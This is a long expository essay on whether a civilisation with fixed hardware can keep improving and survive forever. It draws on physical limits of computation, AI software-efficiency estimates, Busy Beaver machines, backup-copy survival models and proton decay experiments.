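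They prove that an agent's memory limits its interactivity, and that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. To test this, they used agents that observed only their own actions. Each agent tried to act so that a predictor that kept learning could forecast its actions much better than a frozen copy could. An agent built from a deep linear network sustained this by producing a wave whose pattern kept shifting, and it scored higher with more layers. An agent built from a deep network with the nonlinear units common in AI soon collapsed into unpredictable behaviour.

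The theorem about stopping is less impressive than it sounds, because the practical measure compares a predictor that learns with one that doesn't, so an agent whose predictor has stopped learning scores zero by definition. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative. A high score also requires little wisdom, since the successful agent could keep its score up forever by changing its habits and relearning them, without knowing more than when it started.

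### Whether keeping up counts as growth

A learner can forget on purpose, but neural networks also often lose useful skills by accident when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this "totally curable", though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats forgetting as a basic consequence of how any learner updates its beliefs, and notes that it happens even when the kind of data stays the same. It finds no consistent relationship between forgetting and training efficiency, so a learner shouldn't simply minimise forgetting.

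How much a learner should keep depends on how long the knowledge will stay useful. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) studies learners that face a series of tasks and judges them by the errors they make as they go, not by how well they remember old tasks. In this framework, the trade-off between retaining old knowledge and adapting to new tasks depends on a "Critical Task Duration". A civilisation would face the same trade-off. If its surroundings changed very slowly, it could safely keep most of what it knew, and it would have fewer new things to learn.

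A learner with fixed memory can keep taking in new information about a changing world forever without knowing any more overall. A weather service that never gets another computer could still make a new forecast every day for a billion years. Its forecasts might improve for a long time as its staff found better methods, but eventually they would stop improving, though they would stay good.

Better methods are the best candidate for lasting growth, because they remain useful after the old weather data are gone. A learning method that works in many different circumstances is close to what Bennett meant by a wise object. But methods also take up memory, so a civilisation's skill at finding things out is limited, even if it always has something new to find out. None of these theorems rules out that skill improving for a very long time.

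## How far a fixed amount of matter can be improved, and how fast

A civilisation that adds no hardware can still rebuild its computers to do more computation per kilogram, and it can write programs that reach the same result in fewer steps. How long this growth lasts depends on how much improvement is possible and how quickly the civilisation makes it.

### Progress in an economy that has stopped growing

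Economists discussed this idea long before anyone applied it to computers. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that an economy whose population and capital had stopped growing would have as much scope as ever for intellectual, moral and social progress. He thought people might improve faster once they stopped worrying about getting ahead. He expected inventions to continue, but to shorten the working day instead of adding to wealth.

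In the 1970s, the American economist Herman Daly turned this into a proposal for a steady-state economy, in which the stock of people and goods stays constant and society maintains it with as little energy and material as it can. Daly distinguished growth, which makes an economy physically bigger, from development, which makes it better. For example, a library with full shelves can still develop by replacing bad books with good ones.

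Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had taught Daly, objected that such an economy would still use up its resources. An economy that never grows but uses a thousandth of a mineral deposit each year will exhaust the deposit in a thousand years. In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), he argued that even a shrinking economy can't last forever in a finite environment unless it shrinks towards nothing. Daly accepted that no steady state is eternal and defended his proposal as a way to make the stock last longer.

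Fixed hardware faces the same objection, since it has to use free energy to correct errors for as long as it runs. But the objection is about how long a fixed stock lasts, while Mill's claim was about how much its owners can improve in the meantime. He assumed they had plenty of room to improve, and for computers physicists can estimate how much room there is.

### How much one kilogram could compute

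Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, shows that an isolated system with average energy E takes at least h/4E to move from one state to a distinct one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Two states are distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart. A system with one joule of energy can therefore make at most 6 × 10³³ such changes a second, and this limit is proportional to the energy.

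A mass m has energy mc², where c is the speed of light. In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann used this to propose that each kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd reports in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics found mistakes in Bremermann's reasoning, including a misreading of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd instead applied Margolus and Levitin's result to a kilogram of matter and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

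The limit on memory comes from entropy, which measures how many arrangements a system can take. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram confined to one litre could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all its mass turned into radiation. The Bekenstein bound is more general and depends only on a system's energy E and radius R. It allows at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, so Lloyd's estimate is far stricter.

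Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is not a realistic prospect. Its memory would be at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, removing those errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun produces. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole wouldn't help, because the hole could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

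Lloyd's estimate for ordinary solid matter is more useful. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and each might store one bit. If the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

For comparison, a leading AI processor in 2026 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit arithmetic operations a second, uses around two kilowatts and has about 300 gigabytes of memory. The estimates below assume that each arithmetic operation takes about a hundred elementary ones and that the processor weighs about a kilogram. Both figures are rough, but a tenfold error in either would change the results by only three or four doublings.

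| | 2026 processor | Ceiling | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, ordinary matter | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁴⁰ | 71 |
| Operations per second, all mass used as energy | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 106 |
| Bits of memory, one per nucleus | 2.4 × 10¹² | 10²⁵ | 42 |
| Bits of memory, all mass turned into radiation | 2.4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10³¹ | 63 |
| Operations per joule, erasing a bit each time at 300 kelvin | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 17 |

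The last row matters most for machines that erase data. At room temperature, 10⁴⁰ erasures a second would take at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A kilogram of hardware could approach its 71 doublings only if almost all its operations were reversible. If it kept erasing a bit at every step on the same two kilowatts, it could complete only 17 doublings, or somewhat more in colder surroundings.

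These factors are large, but reaching them takes few doublings. If performance doubled every two years, as it has under Moore's law, the 17 doublings would take 34 years and the 71 would take 142. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, quotes Lloyd's estimate that Moore's law would close the gap between the computers of his day and the ultimate one-kilogram machine in 250 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the law would last that long.

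The speed limits may be less certain than they seem. In 2017, the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum systems that can go through many steps of a long computation while using arbitrarily little energy per unit of speed. He argued that energy alone doesn't limit how fast a computer can run, and that a speed limit also requires assuming limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Both assumptions are reasonable for a kilogram of hardware, but the resulting ceiling would differ from Lloyd's. The difference would matter little unless the new ceiling were vastly higher, since even a ceiling a million times as high allows only about 20 more doublings of speed.

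### Better programs on the same chips

Software improvements have limits too, and for some tasks programmers have almost reached them. Merge sort, a method from 1945, puts a million items in order with at most 18.95 million comparisons. Mathematicians have proved that any method that works by comparing items will sometimes need at least about 18.49 million, so further improvements could lower merge sort's maximum by less than 3 per cent.

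AI software is probably much further from its limits, and it is improving quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four estimates of this rate, each measuring how much less computing power is needed to reach the same performance a year later.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running open AI models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
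| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | not given |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight, because his argument depends on running costs, and divides the rest equally among the others. The result is about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. But the last estimate is more worrying for a civilisation with fixed hardware than its small weight suggests. It comes from experiments that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. These accounted for a gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, of which only 2.6 times was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as developers use more computing power, so a civilisation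 that stopped adding chips might lose much of that growth as well.

Past growth also depended on hiring. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022. For software to keep improving without new people or chips, the software itself has to do the extra research. More efficient AI lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which can then look for further efficiencies. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

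Tadepalli compares these two effects with a number, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, each round of research raises efficiency enough to make the next round faster, and if r is below 1, progress slows. His estimate is 1.07, which means that doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and most other central estimates in the literature are between 0.8 and 2.

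In the model's equations, ignoring duplicated work, research accumulates at a rate proportional to C^r, where C is the research done so far. If r is 1, both C and efficiency grow exponentially. If r is 0.5, C grows as the square of time and efficiency grows in proportion to time, so the civilisation gains the same amount of efficiency each year and its percentage growth falls. If r is more than 1, the equations make efficiency infinite on a particular date, so they must leave out whatever would stop it.

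The second condition is that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Tadepalli finds that this condition is easier to meet. He drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges of his estimates, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

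His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which would be in seriously short supply on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this problem by holding everything constant except algorithm quality. They ask how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output.

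Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited extra researchers could at most double the rate of research, because they would mostly be waiting for chips. If it is 2.58, a million times as many researchers would do about 300,000 times as much research. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu found 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but roughly zero when they counted only experiments as large as the biggest current models. The same study therefore supports both the view that software can improve rapidly on fixed chips and the view that it would soon stall.

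Even if progress accelerates, it can't do so forever. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that the feedback loop must level off but puts the limit far above today's level. It estimates very roughly that people learn 100,000 times more efficiently than language models, judging by the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, and suggests that the best possible software could be far more efficient than a brain. It argues that a software feedback loop could multiply the effective computing power used in training by a million within a decade.

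At 2.5 times a year, a million-fold improvement would take 15 years and a trillion-fold improvement would take 30. At the estimated rate of 1.09 times a year, a million-fold improvement would take about 150 years. Nobody has good evidence about where the limit is. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), says he based its estimates of the limits on interviews with people about possible improvements and how large they might be. He calls these estimates especially speculative and agrees that their range should be much wider. But as long as growth stayed exponential, a wrong estimate of the limit would have relatively little effect on when it was reached, because squaring the possible improvement only doubles the time it takes.

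### Whether value per atom has a limit

These ceilings apply to speed, memory and efficiency. Other things people may care about, such as how valuable their lives are, might keep growing after all three have stopped.

The economist Robin Hanson observed that an investment earning 2 per cent a year for 12,000 years would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky replied that the observable universe doesn't have that many atoms. Hanson answered that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom.

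Yudkowsky looked for an example of something tiny and enormously valuable, and imagined a memory card that listed 10,000 Busy Beaver machines. A Busy Beaver machine is the Turing machine program that runs longest before halting, among all programs of the same size that start with a blank tape and eventually halt. A program's size is roughly the number of lines in its table of instructions.

The list would take up only about 180 megabytes in a simple encoding, but it could be used to answer a vast number of mathematical questions. To find out whether a program of size n ever halts, the list's owner could run the program alongside the champion of that size. A program still running when the champion halted would never halt. As with Chaitin's Ω, this could settle Goldbach's conjecture. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't necessarily agree with a mathematician who valued the card above the rest of the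 observable universe, but he would see the point.

A commenter replied that the card would be nearly useless because the champions take so long to run. They guessed that a computer built from the entire observable universe might be able to use the list up to about size seven. More recent results suggest that this guess was too high.

| Size | Steps before the champion halts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
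| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | More than a tower of ten million 10s |

In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved the value for size five, which mathematicians had suspected for decades. The bound for size six dates from 2025. It is a tower of 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on for ten million levels. A tower of three levels already has ten billion digits. A universe limited to 10¹²⁰ operations could not run the size-six machine behind this bound to the end.

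But mathematicians got that bound by working out what the program does and skipping almost all its steps. So the card might be more useful than the commenter thought, since it would show people which programs were worth understanding, though they would still have to work out what those programs do.

The commenter would have preferred a list that says whether each program halts. Looking up an answer would be quick, but the list would be much longer. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ programs of size six, so one bit for each would fill the example machine's memory more than 200 times. Yudkowsky had already conceded, in describing the card, that dense information has dense value only if its owner can use it without a great deal of computing. A civilisation with fixed hardware can't build more computers to do that work.

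Hanson doesn't expect value to grow without limit either, and argues in *Limits To Growth* that current growth can't last another 10,000 years. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so in that time it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. There are about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years. With ten billion people alive today, each atom would on average have to support either 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher. Vinding points out that growth at this rate would reach one person per atom in only 3,000 years. Even if the economy doubled once a century, after a million years each atom would have to support 10²⁹⁵⁰ people.

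Hanson thinks it is physically impossible for an atom to support so many lives worth having. The harder question is whether one life could be that good, and he tests this with a gamble. A person has barely enough to live on and measures the benefit of an income by its square root, so four times the income is twice as good. They can either move up to today's average income, 20 times as high, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10¹⁴⁰-fold standard of living only if every die shows a 1. The chance of winning is 1 in 10⁶⁹, but the prize is 10⁷⁰ times as good as their present life, so they should prefer the dice. Hanson can't imagine any experience that would make a human want that gamble.

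The economist Bryan Caplan objects that virtual reality could make someone a god whose every thought comes true, and asks why this wouldn't be infinitely better than an ordinary life. Hanson replies with the same gamble as before. If life in the simulation were infinitely better, people would give up half their income for any chance of entering it, however small, but they don't seem to want anything that much.

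This doesn't contradict Hanson's remark about value per atom. Physics sets no maximum price for an atom, but people's preferences do seem to limit how much better their lives can get. He allows that someone could design creatures with more extreme preferences, but it is doubtful whether that would count as growth. Yudkowsky makes fun of a similar shortcut by imagining a brain that records its pleasure as a number. In 64-bit floating-point format, the number could rise by 10 per cent a year for over 7,000 years, and the owner could then switch to a longer format with almost no change to the hardware. Nobody knows whether a bigger number would make anyone happier, and it wouldn't make them wiser.

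### How much improvement people would demand

If value does depend on the size of a mind, the time before growth ends depends mainly on how much improvement people insist on. Yudkowsky gave two reasons they might want to improve by a steady percentage each year. People notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so a candle that brightens a dark room makes no visible difference in sunlight. A larger mind also forms larger memories, and it may have to grow in proportion to absorb them.

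He supposed that value rises as the cube of a mind's size and must grow by 2 per cent a year. The size then has to grow by 0.66 per cent a year, because 1.0066 cubed is about 1.02. At this rate, a mind becomes ten times as large every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, which allows 80 tenfold increases, so he concluded that the mind would run out of atoms after about 28,000 years.

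This estimate is too generous, because it starts with a mind made of a single atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases and roughly 19,000 years. In that time, a civilisation travelling at the speed of light couldn't cross our galaxy, which has far fewer atoms than the universe. But the calculation assumes that minds never use their atoms more efficiently. Each tenfold improvement in efficiency would add 350 years.

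The table below shows how long computation would take to grow by each of two factors at different rates. The first factor, about 2 × 10²¹, is the gap between a 2026 processor and the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. The second is Yudkowsky's factor of 10⁸⁰, ignoring the time needed to reach the atoms.

| Growth demanded | Better use of one kilogram | All the atoms in the observable universe |
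|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years | 140 years | 530 years |
| 2 per cent a year | 2,500 years | 9,300 years |
| 0.66 per cent a year (value up 2 per cent, by the cube rule) | 7,400 years | 28,000 years |
| 1 per cent a century | 490,000 years | 1.9 million years |
| The same amount each year, 2 per cent of the starting size | 10²³ years | 5 × 10⁸¹ years |

If computation grows at any steady percentage rate, using all the matter in the universe would sustain that growth for less than four times as long as making better use of a single kilogram. A civilisation would therefore gain surprisingly little time by expanding. Expansion would also do little to prolong exponential growth in energy use. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use rose by 2.3 per cent a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in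 the galaxy within 2,500.

If a civilisation accepted the same absolute gain each year instead of a compounding one, its first year's improvement would be identical, but it could keep improving one kilogram of matter for 10²³ years if nothing else stopped it. Yudkowsky thinks that minds growing at a constant rate could last until the end of the universe in many cosmological models. Their population could grow too, since the matter within reach of a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light increases as the cube of time. A commenter objected that the information a sphere can hold without collapsing into a black hole grows only with its surface area, but that would still let a single mind grow by the same amount each year.

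People could also accept ever smaller gains. If a mind gained 2 per cent of its starting size in the first year, half of that first gain in the second year, a third of it in the third, and so on, its total gain would have no ceiling, but after a trillion years it would have grown by only 56 per cent. If each year's gain were instead half the previous year's, the total would never reach 4 per cent. On digital hardware, even these gains would stop once the machine ran out of new states.

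Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2001, on a mailing list where someone had worried about getting bored after a trillion years. He suggested that the range of interesting things to explore might grow exponentially with a mind's processing power. If so, a brain perhaps a few times as capable as a human one could think a trillion times faster for as long as the universe has existed without running out of them, and a mind that grew only as the logarithm of time would never run out. But he added that minds might need a minimum percentage growth to stay satisfied, and that even 1 per cent per subjective century would soon require exotic ways of getting resources.

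If Yudkowsky's exponential guess is right and the value of what a machine could hold doubles with every extra bit, 10¹⁵ bits would allow 10¹⁵ doublings. At 2 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so the owners of fixed hardware could keep improving for 3.5 × 10¹⁶ years by filling their memory with better things. If value grows only as the cube of size, a full memory allows far less improvement. Nobody knows how to measure which is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky's evidence is that humans seem to have far more than four times as many interesting things to do as chimpanzees, although our brains are only about four times as large.

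### Whether there will always be something new to learn

A mind with plenty of capacity could still run out of worthwhile ways to use it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an immortal called Peer has mastered mathematics, written hundreds of operas and studied the brain for 67 years. He now carves table legs, having altered himself to find this fascinating. He has finished 162,329 of them, and the last one taught him nothing he hadn't learned from the others. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying.

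Learning uses up opportunities to learn. Someone who works out how to solve a Rubik's Cube may discover a sequence of moves that makes three pieces trade places and leaves the rest alone, an idea that helps with many other problems. They would then learn less from solving a larger cube, because they already know this idea. A mind that learns quickly might therefore run out of interesting problems quickly.

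Yudkowsky replies that learning also brings new problems within reach. Someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube can more easily invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and some ideas can't be reached without earlier ones. A mind with N bits can represent about 2^N problems, though most are trivial, hopeless or much the same as others. He argues that even if the number of interesting problems grew only as N², there would still be more than a mind of fixed size could bear to work through.

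Yudkowsky returns to the Busy Beaver machines to suggest that the supply might be endless. No single program can compute the champion's running time for every size, because it could then decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The running times also grow faster than any function a program can compute. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that each larger champion behaves in a new way that no summary of the smaller ones could predict. Someone with unlimited time could run every program of a given size and eventually see the champion halt, but they could never be certain that no other program would halt later.

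He calls arguments of this kind dangerous and says that this one works "inconclusively and only by loose analogies". The number of deep ideas known so far is always finite, but we can't infer from this how many remain. People may also find all the deep ones and be left with facts like the product of 845 and 109. One commenter couldn't see why solving the nth arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than carving the nth table leg.

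Recent work on Busy Beavers partly supports him. Some small programs behave in ways that surprise mathematicians, and one obstacle to solving size six is a program whose behaviour resembles the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers. But one program with fewer than 750 instruction lines halts only if standard set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, it can't prove that this program runs forever, so it can't establish the champion's running time at that size either. People would need new axioms to go further, and they might learn nothing more than that from much larger champions.

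The argument also applies less well to fixed hardware, because Yudkowsky's endless series of insights requires a learner with endless time and a memory that can grow. He believes that however large a brain is, some ideas require a larger one, and that people would want to become more intelligent before they had explored more than a tiny part of what was open to them. If he is right, there will always be something new to learn, but a civilisation that never adds to its hardware will eventually be unable to understand it. Egan seems to believe that human beings can understand anything there is to understand. In that case, a larger mind would reach the same ideas sooner, and a civilisation with fixed hardware would mainly need time.

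## Whether fixed hardware can last forever

How much time a civilisation has to learn depends partly on how long its machines survive. Suppose an accident that would destroy all its hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The chance of surviving t years is then 0.999999 to the power t, which is about 37 per cent after one million years and 0.0045 per cent, or 1 in 22,000, after ten million. This chance is positive for any finite number of years but approaches zero as the years increase, so the chance of lasting forever is zero. With a smaller constant risk, the hardware would probably last longer, but its chance of lasting forever would still be zero.

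The civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if it keeps reducing the risk fast enough. If the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third, the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the chance never falls below one half, because these risks add up to a finite total. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) expresses such totals as "years at risk". If a small yearly risk falls by 40 per cent every year, the infinite future is as dangerous as two and a half years at the original risk. Eubanks distinguishes two ways to reduce risk, being many and being smart.

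### Backup copies

A civilisation can divide its hardware into several machines that each hold everything it wants to keep. When one fails, the others rebuild it. The civilisation loses everything only if all its machines fail in the same period, before any can make repairs. If each of n machines fails independently with probability p in a period, the probability that they all fail in that period is pⁿ. The table uses p = 0.01.

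| Machines | Chance that all fail in one period | Periods before the total risk reaches about 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| 26 | 10⁻⁵² | 10⁵⁰ |

If n stays fixed, the risk pⁿ is constant, so the civilisation still loses everything eventually. But a few dozen machines could delay that loss for an extremely long time.

Copies take up memory. If 26 machines share the 10¹⁵ bits of the example machine, the civilisation can store only a twenty-sixth as much. An error-correcting code uses far less extra memory. It can spread data over 1,000 small machines so that any 900 of them are enough to recover all of it, which takes up only a tenth of the civilisation's memory. If each machine fails independently with probability 0.01 in a given period, the chance that more than 100 fail in that period is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

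### How many copies it takes to last forever

Suppose the civilisation keeps adding machines, so that it has c ln t of them in period t. The chance that they all fail in that period is

p^(c ln t) = t^(−c ln(1/p)).

The sum of these chances over all periods is finite if c ln(1/p) is more than 1. The chances from some period onwards then add up to less than 1, so the civilisation has a positive chance of lasting forever, provided it always has at least one machine. If c ln(1/p) is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and the civilisation is certain to lose everything at some point.

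When p is 0.01, ln(1/p) is about 4.6, so c has to be more than about 0.22. The civilisation then has to add slightly more than one machine each time its age grows a hundredfold, which comes to just over 25 machines after 10⁵⁰ periods. A more cautious civilisation could start with two machines and add one each time its age grew tenfold. The risk would add up to 0.09 per cent over the first nine periods, 0.009 per cent over the next 90, and so on, for a total of 0.1 per cent, so it would have at least a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting forever. After 10⁵⁰ periods it would need only 52 machines.

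Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) prove a slightly different form of the same result in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. In their model, each copy disappears with probability µ per period, survivors replace the lost copies, and the number of copies grows as the logarithm of t to base a. Survival is possible if a is between 1 and 1/µ. They also show that there is no slowest schedule that works, because a civilisation can always delay its next copy for a while and still have some chance of lasting forever.

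So lasting forever may require hardware that grows without limit, though very slowly. If each machine weighed a kilogram, the cautious schedule wouldn't use up the mass of the Earth until the civilisation's age in periods had about 6 × 10²⁴ digits. A civilisation that added no matter could follow the schedule by dividing its hardware among more and more copies, but each copy would hold less and less. Codes would need much less hardware than copies, but they couldn't make such a civilisation last forever, because a finite amount of matter has only finitely many parts that can fail independently.

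### Safer machines instead of more machines

A civilisation could also keep n fixed and reduce p. Suppose it has three machines, each with a failure risk of 0.01/√t in period t. The chance that all three fail in that period is then 10⁻⁶/t^1.5, and these chances add up to less than three in a million over all time. More generally, if each machine's risk falls as t^−α, any fixed number of machines greater than 1/α is enough to keep the sum finite.

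Sandberg and Armstrong write that the number of copies would still have to grow if α were less than 1. However, they measure time in units of equal risk, which in effect makes repairs less frequent as the machines get safer. If the civilisation makes repairs at regular intervals, it doesn't need to add machines.

A machine with a fixed number of parts probably cannot keep getting safer forever. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that any finite protection leaves some random events, such as a quantum fluctuation, that could defeat it. Krauss and Starkman make a similar argument about failing alarm clocks. Dangers from outside differ because the civilisation may be able to predict and avoid them.

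Eubanks studies prediction with a simple game. On each turn the environment is safe, deadly or neutral, and a player chooses whether to engage with it or wait. Engaging on a safe turn extends the player's life, while engaging on a deadly turn ends it. Suppose odd turns are safe and even turns are deadly, except odd multiples of 999, which are deadly too. A player that has learned only the odd-even rule does well until turn 999, when it engages and dies. A varied population would probably include a few players that happened to wait on that turn, and their descendants would carry on.

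A single player has to find the deeper rule before the exception kills it. Eubanks concludes that the player must keep getting smarter and more complex, which a civilisation with fixed memory can't do forever. But a player can be much simpler than its environment. If every even turn and every prime turn is safe, a player can survive forever by engaging only on even turns, without knowing what a prime number is. So a player with fixed memory can survive if the world has a safe pattern simple enough to fit in that memory.

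### Disasters that reach every copy

The calculation with pⁿ assumes that machines fail independently, but a single exploding star, software bug or attack by a rival might destroy them all. If such a disaster has a constant chance of one in a billion each year, the civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion years and no chance of surviving forever. If p is 0.01 per year, the risk of five machines all failing independently is already a tenth of this shared risk, so a sixth machine would add almost no protection. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice.

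Partly correlated failures do much less harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fixed share of the copies always fail together and the rest fail independently. If that share were half, the civilisation would need about 102 machines to be as safe as with 52 independent ones, and the number needed would still grow only as the logarithm of time. The system that detects and replaces failed machines can also break, so it needs backups too.

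The civilisation might also destroy itself through a flaw that all its copies share. Eubanks argues that a machine able to rewrite its own program can't be sure of keeping its will to survive, because checking this in general would require solving the halting problem. He suggests reducing its estimated chance of survival by Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a random program halts. This seems too pessimistic, since careful designers wouldn't choose programs at random and could make only changes they had proved safe. The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory, so a larger machine could in principle check a smaller one with fixed memory, though the civilisation might not have one.

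Risks can also vary over time. In the 2005 online discussion *many worlds theory of immortality*, Stathis Papaioannou considered a person whose copies double in every period. He argued that if all the copies share a risk of death that varies at random, it will sometimes come so close to 1 that they are certain to all die eventually, however fast their number grows. Jesse Mazer replied that only a risk even closer to 1 can wipe out a larger population, and such a risk is less likely to occur, so whether they all die depends on how the risk varies. Papaioannou conceded that Mazer had the better argument and admitted to not having done the mathematics.

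If the shared risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, all n copies fail with probability 1/(n + 1). A person who starts with one copy and doubles the number every period then has about a 21 per cent chance of living forever, so Papaioannou's conclusion is wrong in this case. Adding one copy per period isn't enough, because the failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … have no finite total, and logarithmic growth is slower still. Doubling can also fail if the risk is close enough to 1 often enough. And no one could keep doubling forever, because the matter within reach grows no faster than the cube of time.

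Mazer also doubted that every copy would face the same risk. If each copy's risk varies independently and averages 0.01, the chance that all n fail is again 0.01ⁿ, and logarithmic growth is enough. A civilisation can make the risks more independent by putting its machines in different places and building them differently. Archives already keep data on both disk and tape, because a software bug that corrupts one is unlikely to affect the other.

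Spreading machines out makes repairs slower, however. If two machines are 100,000 light years apart and one fails, help can't arrive from the other for at least 200,000 years, because the news has to travel one way and the help has to travel back. For a machine to have only a 1 per cent risk of failing in that time, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 20 million. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, machines in distant galaxies will eventually be unable to repair one another. Machines close enough to help one another may be more likely to be hit by the same disaster.

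### The decay of matter

If a civilisation avoided every disaster, the material of its machines would still change. Even at absolute zero, atoms in a solid occasionally tunnel through energy barriers they don't have enough energy to climb. Dyson calculated that an iron atom does this about once in 10⁶⁵ years. Over such times, a rock flows like a liquid into a sphere under its own gravity. Lighter atoms tunnel much sooner, and Dyson's formula gives roughly 10⁴⁰ years for silicon, the main material of computer chips.

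Repair can offset this easily. A kilogram of silicon has about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at that rate only one would move every 500 trillion years. The civilisation needs a little free energy to put it back, but no new matter.

Nuclei also change by tunnelling. Over about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, lighter elements fuse and heavier ones break up until all ordinary matter is iron. Much later, after 10 to the power 10²⁶ years, solid objects may collapse into black holes. This estimate assumes that the smallest possible black hole weighs about 20 millionths of a gram, which Dyson thought the most likely of four possibilities. Dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would then be too light to collapse and would last forever. Fixed hardware could therefore survive as a cloud of iron dust, if such a cloud could be made to compute.

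All of this assumes that protons are stable, and no one has seen one decay. But according to *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (Takhistov, 2026), the proton's stability in the standard theory of particle physics follows from which particles and forces the theory happens to contain, not from a basic principle. Many theories that unify the forces predict that protons decay, and some arguments about quantum gravity also suggest this.

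Physicists look for proton decay by monitoring an enormous number of protons for years. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan is a tank lined with light sensors and holding 50,000 tonnes of water. Between 1996 and 2018 it collected data equivalent to monitoring 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons for one year. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) reports no sign of protons decaying into a positron and a neutral pion, the main form of decay in many unified theories. The detector would detect roughly 40 per cent of such decays, so if the lifetime were 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, it should have recorded two or three. The lifetime for this decay is therefore probably longer than that.

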